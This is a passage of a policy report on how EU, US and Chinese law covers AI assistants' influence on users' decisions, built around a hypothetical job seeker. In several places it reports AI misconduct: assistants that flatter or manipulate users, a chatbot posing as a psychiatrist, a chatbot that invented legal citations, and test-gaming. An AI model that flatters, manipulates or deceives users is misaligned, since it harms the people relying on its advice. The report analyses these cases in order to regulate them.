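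Under the guidelines, four conditions must all hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Suppose Ruth's assistant favours Bristol because of its training, nobody at the company intended this, and every statement in its reply is true.

The first condition is that someone has placed the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it. Any assistant offered in the EU meets this condition.

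The second condition is that the system must use subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Ruth reads every word of the reply, so it isn't subliminal in the ordinary sense, and it contains nothing false. Whether it is purposefully manipulative depends on what "purposefully" means. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The Act's text partly supports this, because distorting behaviour may be either the objective or the effect of the technique, but there must still be a manipulative technique. One could argue that flattery is such a technique even if a training process selected it and no person did, and the ban would then cover some sycophantic assistants. It is much harder to argue this about a list of true reasons for moving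 to Bristol. Under the guidelines, authorities should also interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines.

Third, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A regulator could prove for a group that decisions changed. The match rates in the farming cooperative trial, for example, imply that the agent changed at least 36 decisions in every 100, although nobody could say which. Impairment is harder to prove. Ruth learned about rents and the tax on share options from the reply, so the company can say that it left her better informed.

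The last condition is that significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely. If Ruth moves, she gains money and more interesting work but sees less of her father. When both options are defensible, a regulator has no obvious loss to cite. The case would be stronger if an assistant flattered someone with no savings into quitting their job, and far stronger if it encouraged someone to commit suicide.

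An unintended, honest lean therefore meets neither the ban's method requirement nor its harm requirement, and removing the word "purposefully" would not change that. The ban fits the case where the Bristol company secretly pays for a reply that plays on Ruth's fear of being left behind, but she would still have to show significant harm. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require a manipulative technique, but it does require distorted behaviour and significant harm, and it does not cover most users.

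The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. A year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them, and that responsibility for enforcing them was split among many national bodies. So nobody yet knows how an authority would interpret "purposefully".

### The duty to disclose AI, and the new dates

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it is to nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT. The duty matters more for phone calls and for chat windows on shop websites. Even where it applies, it probably does little to improve people's judgement, since a plain reminder of this kind had no detectable effect in the trial of sycophancy labels. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in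 a machine-readable form, which helps to trace a document but gives a user no information about the advice in it. Article 50 does not require a company to disclose which options its assistant tends to favour.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It left the rules most relevant to influence almost unchanged, though many reports described it as a delay. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the deferral does not apply to systems that interact directly with people. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) sets out the two dates for machine-readable marking.

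| Provision of the AI Act | Date it applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, systems new to the market since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans, on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
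| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |

The delay to the high-risk rules makes little difference to Ruth, because those rules cover systems that a company intends for a listed use. An assistant does not become a recruitment system when someone asks it about a job. A change in who enforces the Act may matter more. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, which could make enforcement more centralized.

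### Manipulation as a risk of large models

The AI Act also regulates the models underneath assistants. Companies whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Signatories must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. It specifically mentions long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

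For each risk, a signatory has to decide in advance how much is acceptable, test the model, add safeguards and report to the AI Office. These duties apply even if nobody has identified a victim. That fits the evidence on influence better than Article 5 does, because researchers can measure a model's average effect on many people much more easily than its effect on one person. But the word "strategic" suggests a deliberate plan, so it may not cover an accidental lean towards Bristol, however many people read it.

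Tests of this kind could still reveal something about accidental leans. A company that gave its own model a hidden instruction, as the researchers did in the cooperative trial, would learn how much damage a bad instruction could do, but not which way the model leans without one.

AI companies differ on whether to track manipulation in their risk frameworks, the documents that set out which dangers would make them hold back a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, saying it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political use. It must still examine manipulation under the EU's code of practice, which it signed three months later. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold to its framework for models whose manipulative abilities could be misused to systematically change beliefs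 and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

OpenAI's choice has some justification. Eight weeks of secret persuasion on basic income barely moved opinion, which is far less serious than the harm a biological weapon could cause. However, the researchers in that trial changed only the assistant's instructions, and retraining the model could have made it more persuasive. Either way, a threshold that a company sets at severe harm will not cover a slight bias in everyday advice.

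### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or help people find what others publish. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which made it the first AI assistant in that group. The decision covers no other assistant. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's total number of European users is higher, because OpenAI's published figures count only the use of search, as the company confirmed according to PYMNTS.

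OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the obligations that follow from ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will then have to assess and reduce the service's "systemic risks", which cover illegal content and risks to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit every year and hand over data to regulators on request. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

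Unlike the Article 5 ban, these duties don't require the Commission to find a manipulative technique, a purpose or an injured person. If ChatGPT's answers about a referendum all happened to favour one side, that could be a risk to an electoral process, and OpenAI would have to look for it. Sycophancy could count as a risk to mental well-being. A tendency to favour risky career moves fits none of the risk categories well, even if it affects more people than the other two problems.

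It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the DSA's duties cover. Suppose Ruth asks about rents in Bristol and ChatGPT searches the web, then she asks whether to take the job and it answers without searching. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT clearly acts as one when it answers her first question, but it may not when it answers her second. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) relays Politico's finding that the designation may leave most conversation uncovered. A request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a discussion of whom to vote for might not. Barata, a critic quoted by Tech Policy Press in October 2025, took an even narrower view and wanted to separate tools that only assist a search from elaborated answers, even when those answers start from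 a search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, make the best case for a wider reading. The decision appears to name ChatGPT as a whole without separating its functions. The DSA also requires a company to assess risks from the design of its service "and its related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be such a system. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can now investigate the functions behind the service and, where applicable, any related system. But Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its messaging, which weakens the case for including private conversations.

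The wider reading is probably more workable. The same model writes both of Ruth's answers, and ChatGPT often decides for itself whether to search, so on the narrow reading a user could gain and lose the law's protection several times in ten minutes without noticing. OpenAI also could not do much about sycophancy in answers that use search without changing the model that writes all the others, although it could give the model separate instructions for searching. A court might still hold that lawmakers did not adopt the wider reading, even if it is more workable. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in court, and OpenAI could do the same.

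The label also fits poorly because an assistant writes its own content, while the DSA assumes a neutral intermediary handling other people's, as Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, explains in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. The alternative label, "platform", would have made this mismatch worse. Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that a model's output is somebody else's material.

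Two of the lesser duties could help Ruth more than the general ones. The first is to give researchers access to data. Under the DSA, researchers vetted by regulators can request a company's data to study systemic risks, which could show outsiders what ChatGPT tells large numbers of people. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service, which will not help much because nearly all conversations are private.

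The second duty concerns advertising. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI had announced advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe only weeks before the designation. OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and keep a public archive of the advertisements. A critic could look up any advertisement the software company in Bristol bought. The archive wouldn't show a secret payment for a more favourable reply, but consumer law already forbids hidden advertising.

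Very large services that use recommendation systems must offer at least one version of each that does not rely on profiling the user. Bassini raises the possibility that this rule also covers an assistant's personalised answers, but he considers it unclear whether they count as recommendations. If they do, OpenAI might have to offer Ruth a version of its assistant that ignores what it has learned about her in earlier conversations.

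### The Italian dispute over the same label

Italy's regulators had argued about this label before the Commission chose it. In the three cases on hallucination warnings, the Competition Authority asked the communications regulator, AGCom, for an opinion, as Italian law requires. AGCom refused to give one all three times, most recently in April 2026. According to PPC Land, AGCom considered the chatbots search engines built on generative AI, and therefore intermediaries under the DSA, which it enforces in Italy.

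The Competition Authority disagreed, arguing that a chatbot generates its reply from what the model learned in training and does not return a list of web pages. On DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat, users had to switch web search on, and even then the model might answer from its training. People also use these systems for things other than search, such as solving equations, writing poems and talking about their feelings. The lawyers' network GALA also reports the argument that being a search engine is necessary but not sufficient for being an intermediary. This objection is possible because the DSA lists three kinds of intermediary service without specifying which of them a search engine is.

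The Commission's decision on ChatGPT is closer to AGCom's view, but it does not show that the Competition Authority was wrong. ChatGPT has search built in, whereas the Authority was judging services in which search was optional. The uses that the Authority listed as not being search are also the ones that the designation may not cover.

The Authority also argued that the DSA leaves consumer law intact, so a chatbot that counts as a search engine can still be required to give users a clear warning. Users are therefore better protected than the dispute suggests, because both sets of rules can apply to the same reply. The practical risk is that each regulator will expect the other to handle the hard part, which is advice that is neither a search result nor a false statement.

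### American states and the threat of pre-emption

American law on this subject comes mostly from the states. The attorneys general of dozens of states and territories gave it its widest reading in December 2025, in a letter to 13 companies. These included makers of general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and makers of companion apps, such as Character.AI. The letter warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might already break state laws, including those on consumer protection.

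The letter's signatories asked for safety tests before release, outside audits that could be published without the company's approval, and notices to people who had seen harmful outputs, like those companies send after a data breach. The letter creates no new duty, but its signatories can sue. It is also unusual in naming sycophancy, a word that appears in neither the manipulation ban nor the DSA. Audits have better support than notices, because labels about sycophancy did little to change its influence. The letter doesn't help with leans in general, because an assistant that favours Bristol is not flattering Ruth if she has no view of her own.

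California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, probably covers general-purpose assistants, though a court could decide otherwise. The law regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all do this. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but that exemption is hard to apply to assistants that people use for almost anything. A company could still argue that the legislature clearly had artificial friends in mind. New York's law on AI companions is narrower, since it covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship.

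Even if SB 243 applies, it does little to protect users' judgement. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. When it knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These protections are sensible, but they all concern distress, deception about what the chatbot is, and children. Ruth is thirty-eight and wants advice about work, so the law would not change the reply she gets.

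Two other Californian laws are indirectly relevant. AB 489 forbids AI systems to suggest that they hold a health-care licence, which removes one false source of authority. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Unlike the European code, SB 53 does not list manipulation among these risks.

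Attempts to stop states from regulating AI failed twice in Congress in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress left a similar measure out of that year's defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 243 binds companies unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

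The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state laws but leave their child-safety rules in place. Much of SB 243 might therefore survive. A state law on advice to adults would be more vulnerable, because the order specifically targets laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. A rule requiring an assistant to balance a truthful but one-sided reply is an obvious example.

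### China's rules on human-like services

China has gone furthest in regulating the relationship between people and chatbots. Five government departments adopted the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

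SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the aim of the Chinese rules as balancing innovation against the danger that AI will alienate human emotions or distort human cognition. The consultation draft of December 2025 would have barred providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. This is broader than the European ban, since it does not mention significant harm. It would also have let officials judge which decisions are unreasonable, which is a lot of power when the decision is as personal as whether to move to another city.

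The scope of China's rules is narrower than their aim. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft focused on systems that deliberately act like humans by imitating a personality and ways of thinking and speaking. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* describes the final rules as covering "emotional interaction services". These plainly include companion apps. The rules are not meant for a general-purpose assistant that compares two pension plans, though they might be meant for one that keeps up a warm persona through months of personal conversation. Like California's similar category, this one leaves it unclear whether the rules cover assistants that some people treat as friends.

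According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The DSA's threshold is 450 times that monthly figure. A low threshold makes sense for a product that can harm individual lonely users, while the concern that an assistant will push many people's views in the same direction applies mainly to the largest services.

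China's August 2023 measures on generative AI apply to general-purpose assistants. Providers that offer services to the public must take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. They must also guide users to understand the technology rationally and prevent minors from relying on it excessively. The rule on excessive reliance is a rare example of a law that addresses dependence on an assistant whether or not its answers are correct, but it applies only to minors.

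### Which routes the laws reach

The table shows how far each law covers the five ways an assistant can influence Ruth. It leaves out ordinary consumer and product liability law, which deals mainly with false statements, missing warnings and defects.

| Law | Facts | Options | Recommendation | Tone | Skipped thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Deception that causes significant harm | Only as part of a manipulative technique | Only as part of a manipulative technique | Flattery, arguably, if the harm is significant | No |
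| AI Act, duty to disclose AI | No | No | No | Only by correcting the belief that a human is speaking | No |
| AI Act, code of practice | Strategic deception at scale | Strategic distortion only | Strategic distortion only | Persuasion at scale | No |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, for the listed risks | Perhaps, for the listed risks | Perhaps, if chat without search counts | Perhaps, as a risk to well-being | Doubtful |
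| California's SB 243 | Only about being AI | No | Only on suicide and self-harm | Little, mostly for minors | No |
| China's 2026 measures | Within emotional services | Within emotional services | Within emotional services | Yes, within emotional services | Dependence on emotional services |
| China's 2023 measures | Yes | No | No | No | Minors only |

The laws are strongest on false facts and emotional pressure, and weakest on choices the assistant leaves out. An assistant that wrongly tells Ruth her share options become hers after one year may be breaking one of these laws. One that never mentions she could ask to work from home three days a week has broken none of them, unless the omission was part of a scheme to manipulate her. The DSA comes closest to covering that omission, because it requires OpenAI to look for risks in how its service is designed as well as in what it says. But Ruth's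 choice of job is not on the DSA's list of risks, and she asked about it in a part of the conversation that may not count as search.

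## What new rules are proposed, and what are the objections?

No law now in force would make Ruth's assistant mention that she could ask to work from Leeds, and few of the proposed rules would either, though some could change the advice she gets. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed requiring companies to test assistants for influence, accept a duty of loyalty to users, redesign the interface, stop assistants posing as professionals, or pay when a design harms many people at once. Several of these proposals mainly concern companion apps or teenagers, so not all of them suit an adult with a question about a job.

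### A test for influence

CFG wants companies to evaluate how their AI systems affect human thinking and behaviour, and how those effects add up across society. It also wants outside evaluators and researchers to have independent access to data, partly so that they can develop benchmarks for these evaluations. The proposal therefore relies on tests that nobody has fully designed. Testers could measure how many planted errors people catch, how often they still say "I don't know", or how well they work once the assistant is taken away. They could also measure how far people's decisions shift towards what the assistant favours, which most other rules don't address.

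Regulators could turn the coin-flip method from the farming cooperative trial into a routine test with two parts. In the first, testers put the same open question to the ordinary assistant many times and record the share of replies, *q*, that favour option A. With 400 replies, *q* is accurate to within about five percentage points.

The second part is a trial that assigns people by coin flip to an assistant that leans toward option A or one that leans toward option B. Testers subtract the share who choose A with the B-leaning assistant from the share who choose A with the A-leaning one. This difference, *s*, was 72 percentage points in the cooperative trial. About 800 participants would usually be enough to detect a difference of 10 points, and about 3,100 to detect one of 5.

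If every ordinary reply favours one option or the other, the assistant's lean shifts the share of people choosing A by

*s* × (*q* − 0.5)

compared with an assistant that favours each option half the time. The table gives the shift in people per 100.

| Difference between groups (*s*) | Favours A in 60% of replies | In 75% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 30 points | 3 | 7.5 | 12 |
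| 70 points | 7 | 17.5 | 28 |

A company could reduce the shift by training the model to favour one option less consistently, or by changing the design so that people weigh its advice more carefully. Giving a third group the ordinary assistant would check the formula, because an assistant told to favour an option may argue harder for it than one without such instructions. A fourth group could consult a knowledgeable person, which would add the comparison with human advice that existing experiments lack. Testers would have to choose decisions with modest stakes and tell participants afterwards which option their assistant had favoured.

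The evidence may favour A, so a high *q* is not a fault in itself. A sensible rule would therefore require companies to publish the results and explain the large ones, without setting a limit. Companies could repeat the first part after every update and the second perhaps once a year.

The main objection to testing assistants for balance is that companies would train them just to pass the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only under test conditions, and a developer could similarly balance an assistant's answers to fifty known questions and no others. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the questions secret and changing them often.

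Outside checks have also had a poor start in Europe. *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), from the Prague research centre CETEP, cites research on the first audits under the Digital Services Act. The auditors used different methods for different platforms, and because each audit checked a system at one moment, it could not track changes before the next. Some platforms have delayed or blocked researchers' access to data. CETEP recommends binding deadlines, penalties and public money for "sockpuppet" audits, in which researchers create fake users and record what a system shows them.

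Sockpuppets, which are fake accounts that researchers control, would work well for testing assistants. Researchers could create a hundred fake users who differ only in age and see whether the advice changes, without reading any real person's conversations. But companies can block automated accounts, the method takes considerable expertise, and an update to the assistant can make the results obsolete.

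Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, proposes that an independent body publish ratings of AI companions. He counts ChatGPT as a companion when people use it for emotional support. His model is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Euro NCAP cannot order a manufacturer to do anything, but after the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and Rover stopped making it. In real crashes, the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

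The comparison works for behaviour that is bad on almost any view, such as a poor response to someone in crisis. It works less well for leans, because nobody is hurt when an analyst chooses to measure yield per hectare. Publishing a lean would be more like publishing a car's fuel consumption, which buyers can weigh for themselves.

Goutbeek also wants to remove a legal obstacle to research. Studying a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients in the EU would require classifying it as a medical device and getting the necessary approvals, even though the same patients can use it freely at home. He argues that if it is legal to use these systems for health, it should be legal to study that use.

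### Loyalty and advertising

Radsch complains that AI companies owe their users no loyalty. The professions offer a model for such a duty. A lawyer or doctor must put the client's interests first, avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, and sometimes give unwelcome advice. Bryan Rotella, a lawyer, gives an example in the Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now*. The head of a gaming company wanted to avoid a payout of more than $250 million. His lawyers warned him that his plan would trigger lawsuits, but a chatbot gave him step-by-step instructions. He followed them, and a Delaware court ruled that he had breached the contract.

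A company would breach a duty of loyalty if its assistant recommended the Bristol job because the employer had paid, or used Ruth's worries about her father to sell her something. It would arguably also breach the duty if it kept its assistant flattering because flattered users return. It would not breach the duty if the assistant honestly leaned towards Bristol, because nobody would gain from that at Ruth's expense.

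Advertising is the most pressing test of the idea. In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to put advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and promised to label them clearly and keep them separate from the answers. Goutbeek argues that this reverses the company's incentives. Every prompt costs money to answer, so the ideal subscriber gets a lot of value from little use, while advertising revenue grows with the time people spend, the intimate details they share and how easily they can be influenced. He overstates the case for subscriptions, since a company that needs renewals can also profit from flattery. But advertising adds a third party who gains when the user makes a particular decision.

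A labelled advertisement beside Ruth's reply could be compatible with loyalty, just as a newspaper can carry advertisements and still report honestly. But a payment that changes the reply would be disloyal even if it were labelled, just as a doctor who prescribes whichever drug pays her most is disloyal even if she tells her patients.

The hardest case is one in which no advertiser pays for a particular reply. Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant and keeps the one that earns more from advertising. People who move house buy removals, furniture and insurance, so the version it keeps may be the one that encourages people to move, although nobody intended this. A user could never detect this influence, but the company's records would show how it chose between the versions. A law could therefore forbid companies to train or select models by advertising revenue. OpenAI already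 says that it does not optimise replies for revenue, and such a law would let a regulator check that claim.

Goutbeek proposes a broader restriction, under which a company could carry advertising only if it showed that its product does not respond to therapeutic concerns or simulate empathy. The large assistants do both, so this would come close to banning advertising in them. As a fallback, he proposes banning only paid influence within the answers. He notes that no major provider was selling such influence in April 2026 and that OpenAI's chief executive had ruled it out, so a ban would face little commercial opposition if lawmakers acted soon.

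The objection to the broader restriction is that advertising pays for free access. Goutbeek replies that AI therapy should go through medical approval if it works, and that people lose little by going without it if it doesn't. That reply is weak for a tenant who wants to know whether her landlord can evict her, because health services don't answer legal questions. The narrower ban preserves free access, which is a good reason to prefer it.

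A duty of loyalty to users also faces an objection in principle. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued for treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users duties like those professionals owe their clients. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. Specific prohibitions avoid much of this objection, since directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money.

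It is also unclear what a duty of loyalty would require when a user has quarrelled with a friend. A loyal lawyer takes her client's side, but an assistant that did so would be sycophantic. The duty would have to serve the user's interests, not just her wishes, and someone would have to decide what those interests are. In Ruth's case, that means weighing money against her father, which is the question she started with.

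### Rules for the interface

Governments already regulate many interfaces. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites accessibility rules for people with disabilities and the unsubscribe link that the law requires in marketing emails. The paper is about agents that act for users, but much of its argument also applies to assistants that advise them. A regulator can inspect a screen far more easily than a training process. Feng, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with features that companies have little commercial reason to provide, and testing each requirement on users in case it backfires.

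One proposal is to let users see and edit what a system remembers about them. If Ruth's assistant had stored "bored at work" months ago, she could delete it before asking about Bristol.

*AI Chatbots* (2026), from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, gives lawmakers a longer list of options. These include a break reminder every two hours for all users, an easy way to leave a conversation, and a default version with limited sycophancy and no simulated empathy. Users could choose a warmer version. The default limit on sycophancy has the best experimental support. The break reminders address long emotional conversations, but they would not have helped the analysts in the cooperative trial, because those analysts followed the agent's lean within about an hour.

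Critics expect people to click past required friction, as they learned to do with cookie banners. If an assistant had to ask a question such as "What do you think?" before each answer, anyone in a hurry would probably reply "don't know". Even well-designed friction would slow down users with simple factual questions, so a rule would have to limit it to high-stakes decisions, which the assistant would have to recognise.

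Rotella proposes showing users a notice before each conversation, with the words "This is not a licensed professional" and a warning against relying on the answers for medical, legal or financial advice. He thinks Congress could make this notice a condition of a safe harbour, meaning protection from some lawsuits. He rightly complains that the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" protects the developer but omits what a professional would provide.

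But people would probably come to ignore his notice, as they have the current ones. It would also warn against what many of them opened the assistant to do. The safe harbour makes the proposal worse, because companies would gain legal protection by displaying a sentence that may not protect anyone else. Without the safe harbour, the notice would cost companies little and be mostly harmless.

### Assistants that pose as professionals

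A bill from the New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez would ban chatbots from giving advice while impersonating licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Two bills in Congress have a similar aim. The CHATBOT Act would forbid advertising that implies a chatbot has a licence or that professionals have vetted its output. The GUARD Act would require regular reminders that a chatbot does not provide licensed services. Neither had passed by August 2026, according to JCOTS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a New York law on companion chatbots in October 2026, but it is separate from Gonzalez's bill and covers users under 18 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

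Chatbots sometimes claim professional qualifications. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over "Emilie", a character that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". But *To protect consumers, regulate AI chatbots*, an opinion piece from Politics at NYU, argues that few people mistake ChatGPT for a human doctor, and that the Gonzalez bill could lead to many baseless claims from users who just disliked the advice. The piece also proposes requiring human professionals to explain how they use AI and to review everything it produces. Those rules would be useful, but they wouldn't help people who have no professional to ask.

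How much such a ban would harm users depends on what counts as impersonation. If it means claiming to hold a licence, users lose nothing. If a confident diagnosis is enough, companies would probably make their assistants refuse many medical questions, because refusing carries less legal risk than answering. Suppose that, of 100 people who ask, 90 would gain €50 each from the answer and 10 would lose €300 each. If they have nobody else to ask, refusing them all prevents €3,000 of losses but forgoes €4,500 of gains. If they would all see a doctor promptly after being refused, refusing might benefit them.

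Many people who ask AI for legal or medical advice would not otherwise have seen a professional. Rotella, who wants stronger warnings, acknowledges that people turn to AI because the lawyer doesn't reply and the paediatrician is booked for weeks. A broad ban on such advice would most harm people in that position.

Supporters of limits can reply that bad advice also harms people who never asked for it. Rotella describes a federal lawsuit by an insurance company that had already settled with a disability claimant. The claimant asked a chatbot whether her own lawyer had been gaslighting her. It said yes, then drafted motions and cited cases that don't exist. The insurer alleges that the chatbot acted as an unlicensed attorney. The dispute produced 74 filings and costs of roughly $300,000. This is a strong argument for making someone pay for invented citations, but a weaker one for having chatbots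 refuse to explain settlements to claimants.

Ordinary consumer law may already cover some of the problem. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company's marketing leads average consumers to believe ChatGPT has clinical expertise. If Florida wins, there will be less need for a special law on misleading marketing.

### Compensation for groups

Some harms are clear across a population but not in any one person. CFG therefore wants courts to accept collective claims based on population-level evidence that a design feature impairs people's thinking, even when nobody can prove how it affected them individually. The EU already lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, so the proposal would mainly change what they have to prove.

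Suppose that, of every 100 people who ask an assistant whether to quit their job when they have no savings, 20 would quit anyway. A flattering assistant raises the number to 30. If it talked nobody out of quitting, it caused 10 of the 30 resignations, so the chance that it caused any one of them is a third. A court that requires a claim to be more likely true than not would reject all 30 claims. If a million people asked, the assistant would have caused 100,000 resignations, and every claim would still fail. Individuals could win on these statistics alone only if the assistant had more than doubled the number who quit.

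In a collective claim, the company would pay for the 10 resignations it caused. If each cost €9,000, it would pay €90,000, and the 30 people who resigned would get €3,000 each. One objection is that 20 of them would receive money for a loss the company did not cause, while the other 10 would recover only a third of theirs. But the company would still pay for the full loss it caused, which gives it the right incentive to remove the flattery.

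The method does not work for judgement calls. An experiment might prove that an assistant led 10 people in 100 to move to Bristol, but if half of them were happier there, a court would still have no loss to add up. Collective claims therefore suit errors and harmful flattery much better than a tendency to favour one option. They might also make companies so cautious that their assistants stop giving recommendations.

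DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that traders would have to show that their designs do not exploit users' vulnerability. No company can prove this for every user, but it could present results from a trial of the kind sketched above, which it can run far more easily than a consumer can.

### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The most advanced proposal is the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not yet taken positions on it the day after publication. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches.

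The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision under the proposal. Regulators would then not have to argue this point, as the Italian Competition Authority had to for DeepSeek's free chatbot.

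Article 10 would ban online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it refers to neither a purpose nor significant harm, and it covers every trader with an online interface. An assistant that kept pressing Ruth to upgrade her subscription after she had refused could well break Article 10, but a court would have to decide whether the words of a reply are part of an interface. Her choice of employer also may not count as economic behaviour as a consumer.

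Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reported that a leaked draft of the proposal also contained specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships, and rules for AI shopping agents, which Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) also discusses. Article 17 of the published version treats "certain AI interactions", like autoplay and endless scrolling, as features that can encourage compulsive use, and mostly requires companies to let users turn them off.

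In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises the off switch for leaving users to turn the features off themselves. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that asked for this default in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026). She fears that confusing settings will annoy people as cookie banners did, and that companies will then use the annoyance to argue for weaker rules. She also warns that a company could use the off switch as a defence to a charge of manipulation.

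Industry's main objection is duplication. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, argued before the proposal was published that existing law already covers manipulative design. Apple, Google and TikTok made the same argument, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The objection is partly correct. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often forbids deceptive design, but says the practices have spread anyway because regulators need a complex assessment to prove unfairness in each case. A list of banned practices would shorten that work. Even so, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) say in *Digitalregeln*, a set of German expert comments, that the act's success depends on consistent enforcement.

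### Liberty, cost and thin evidence

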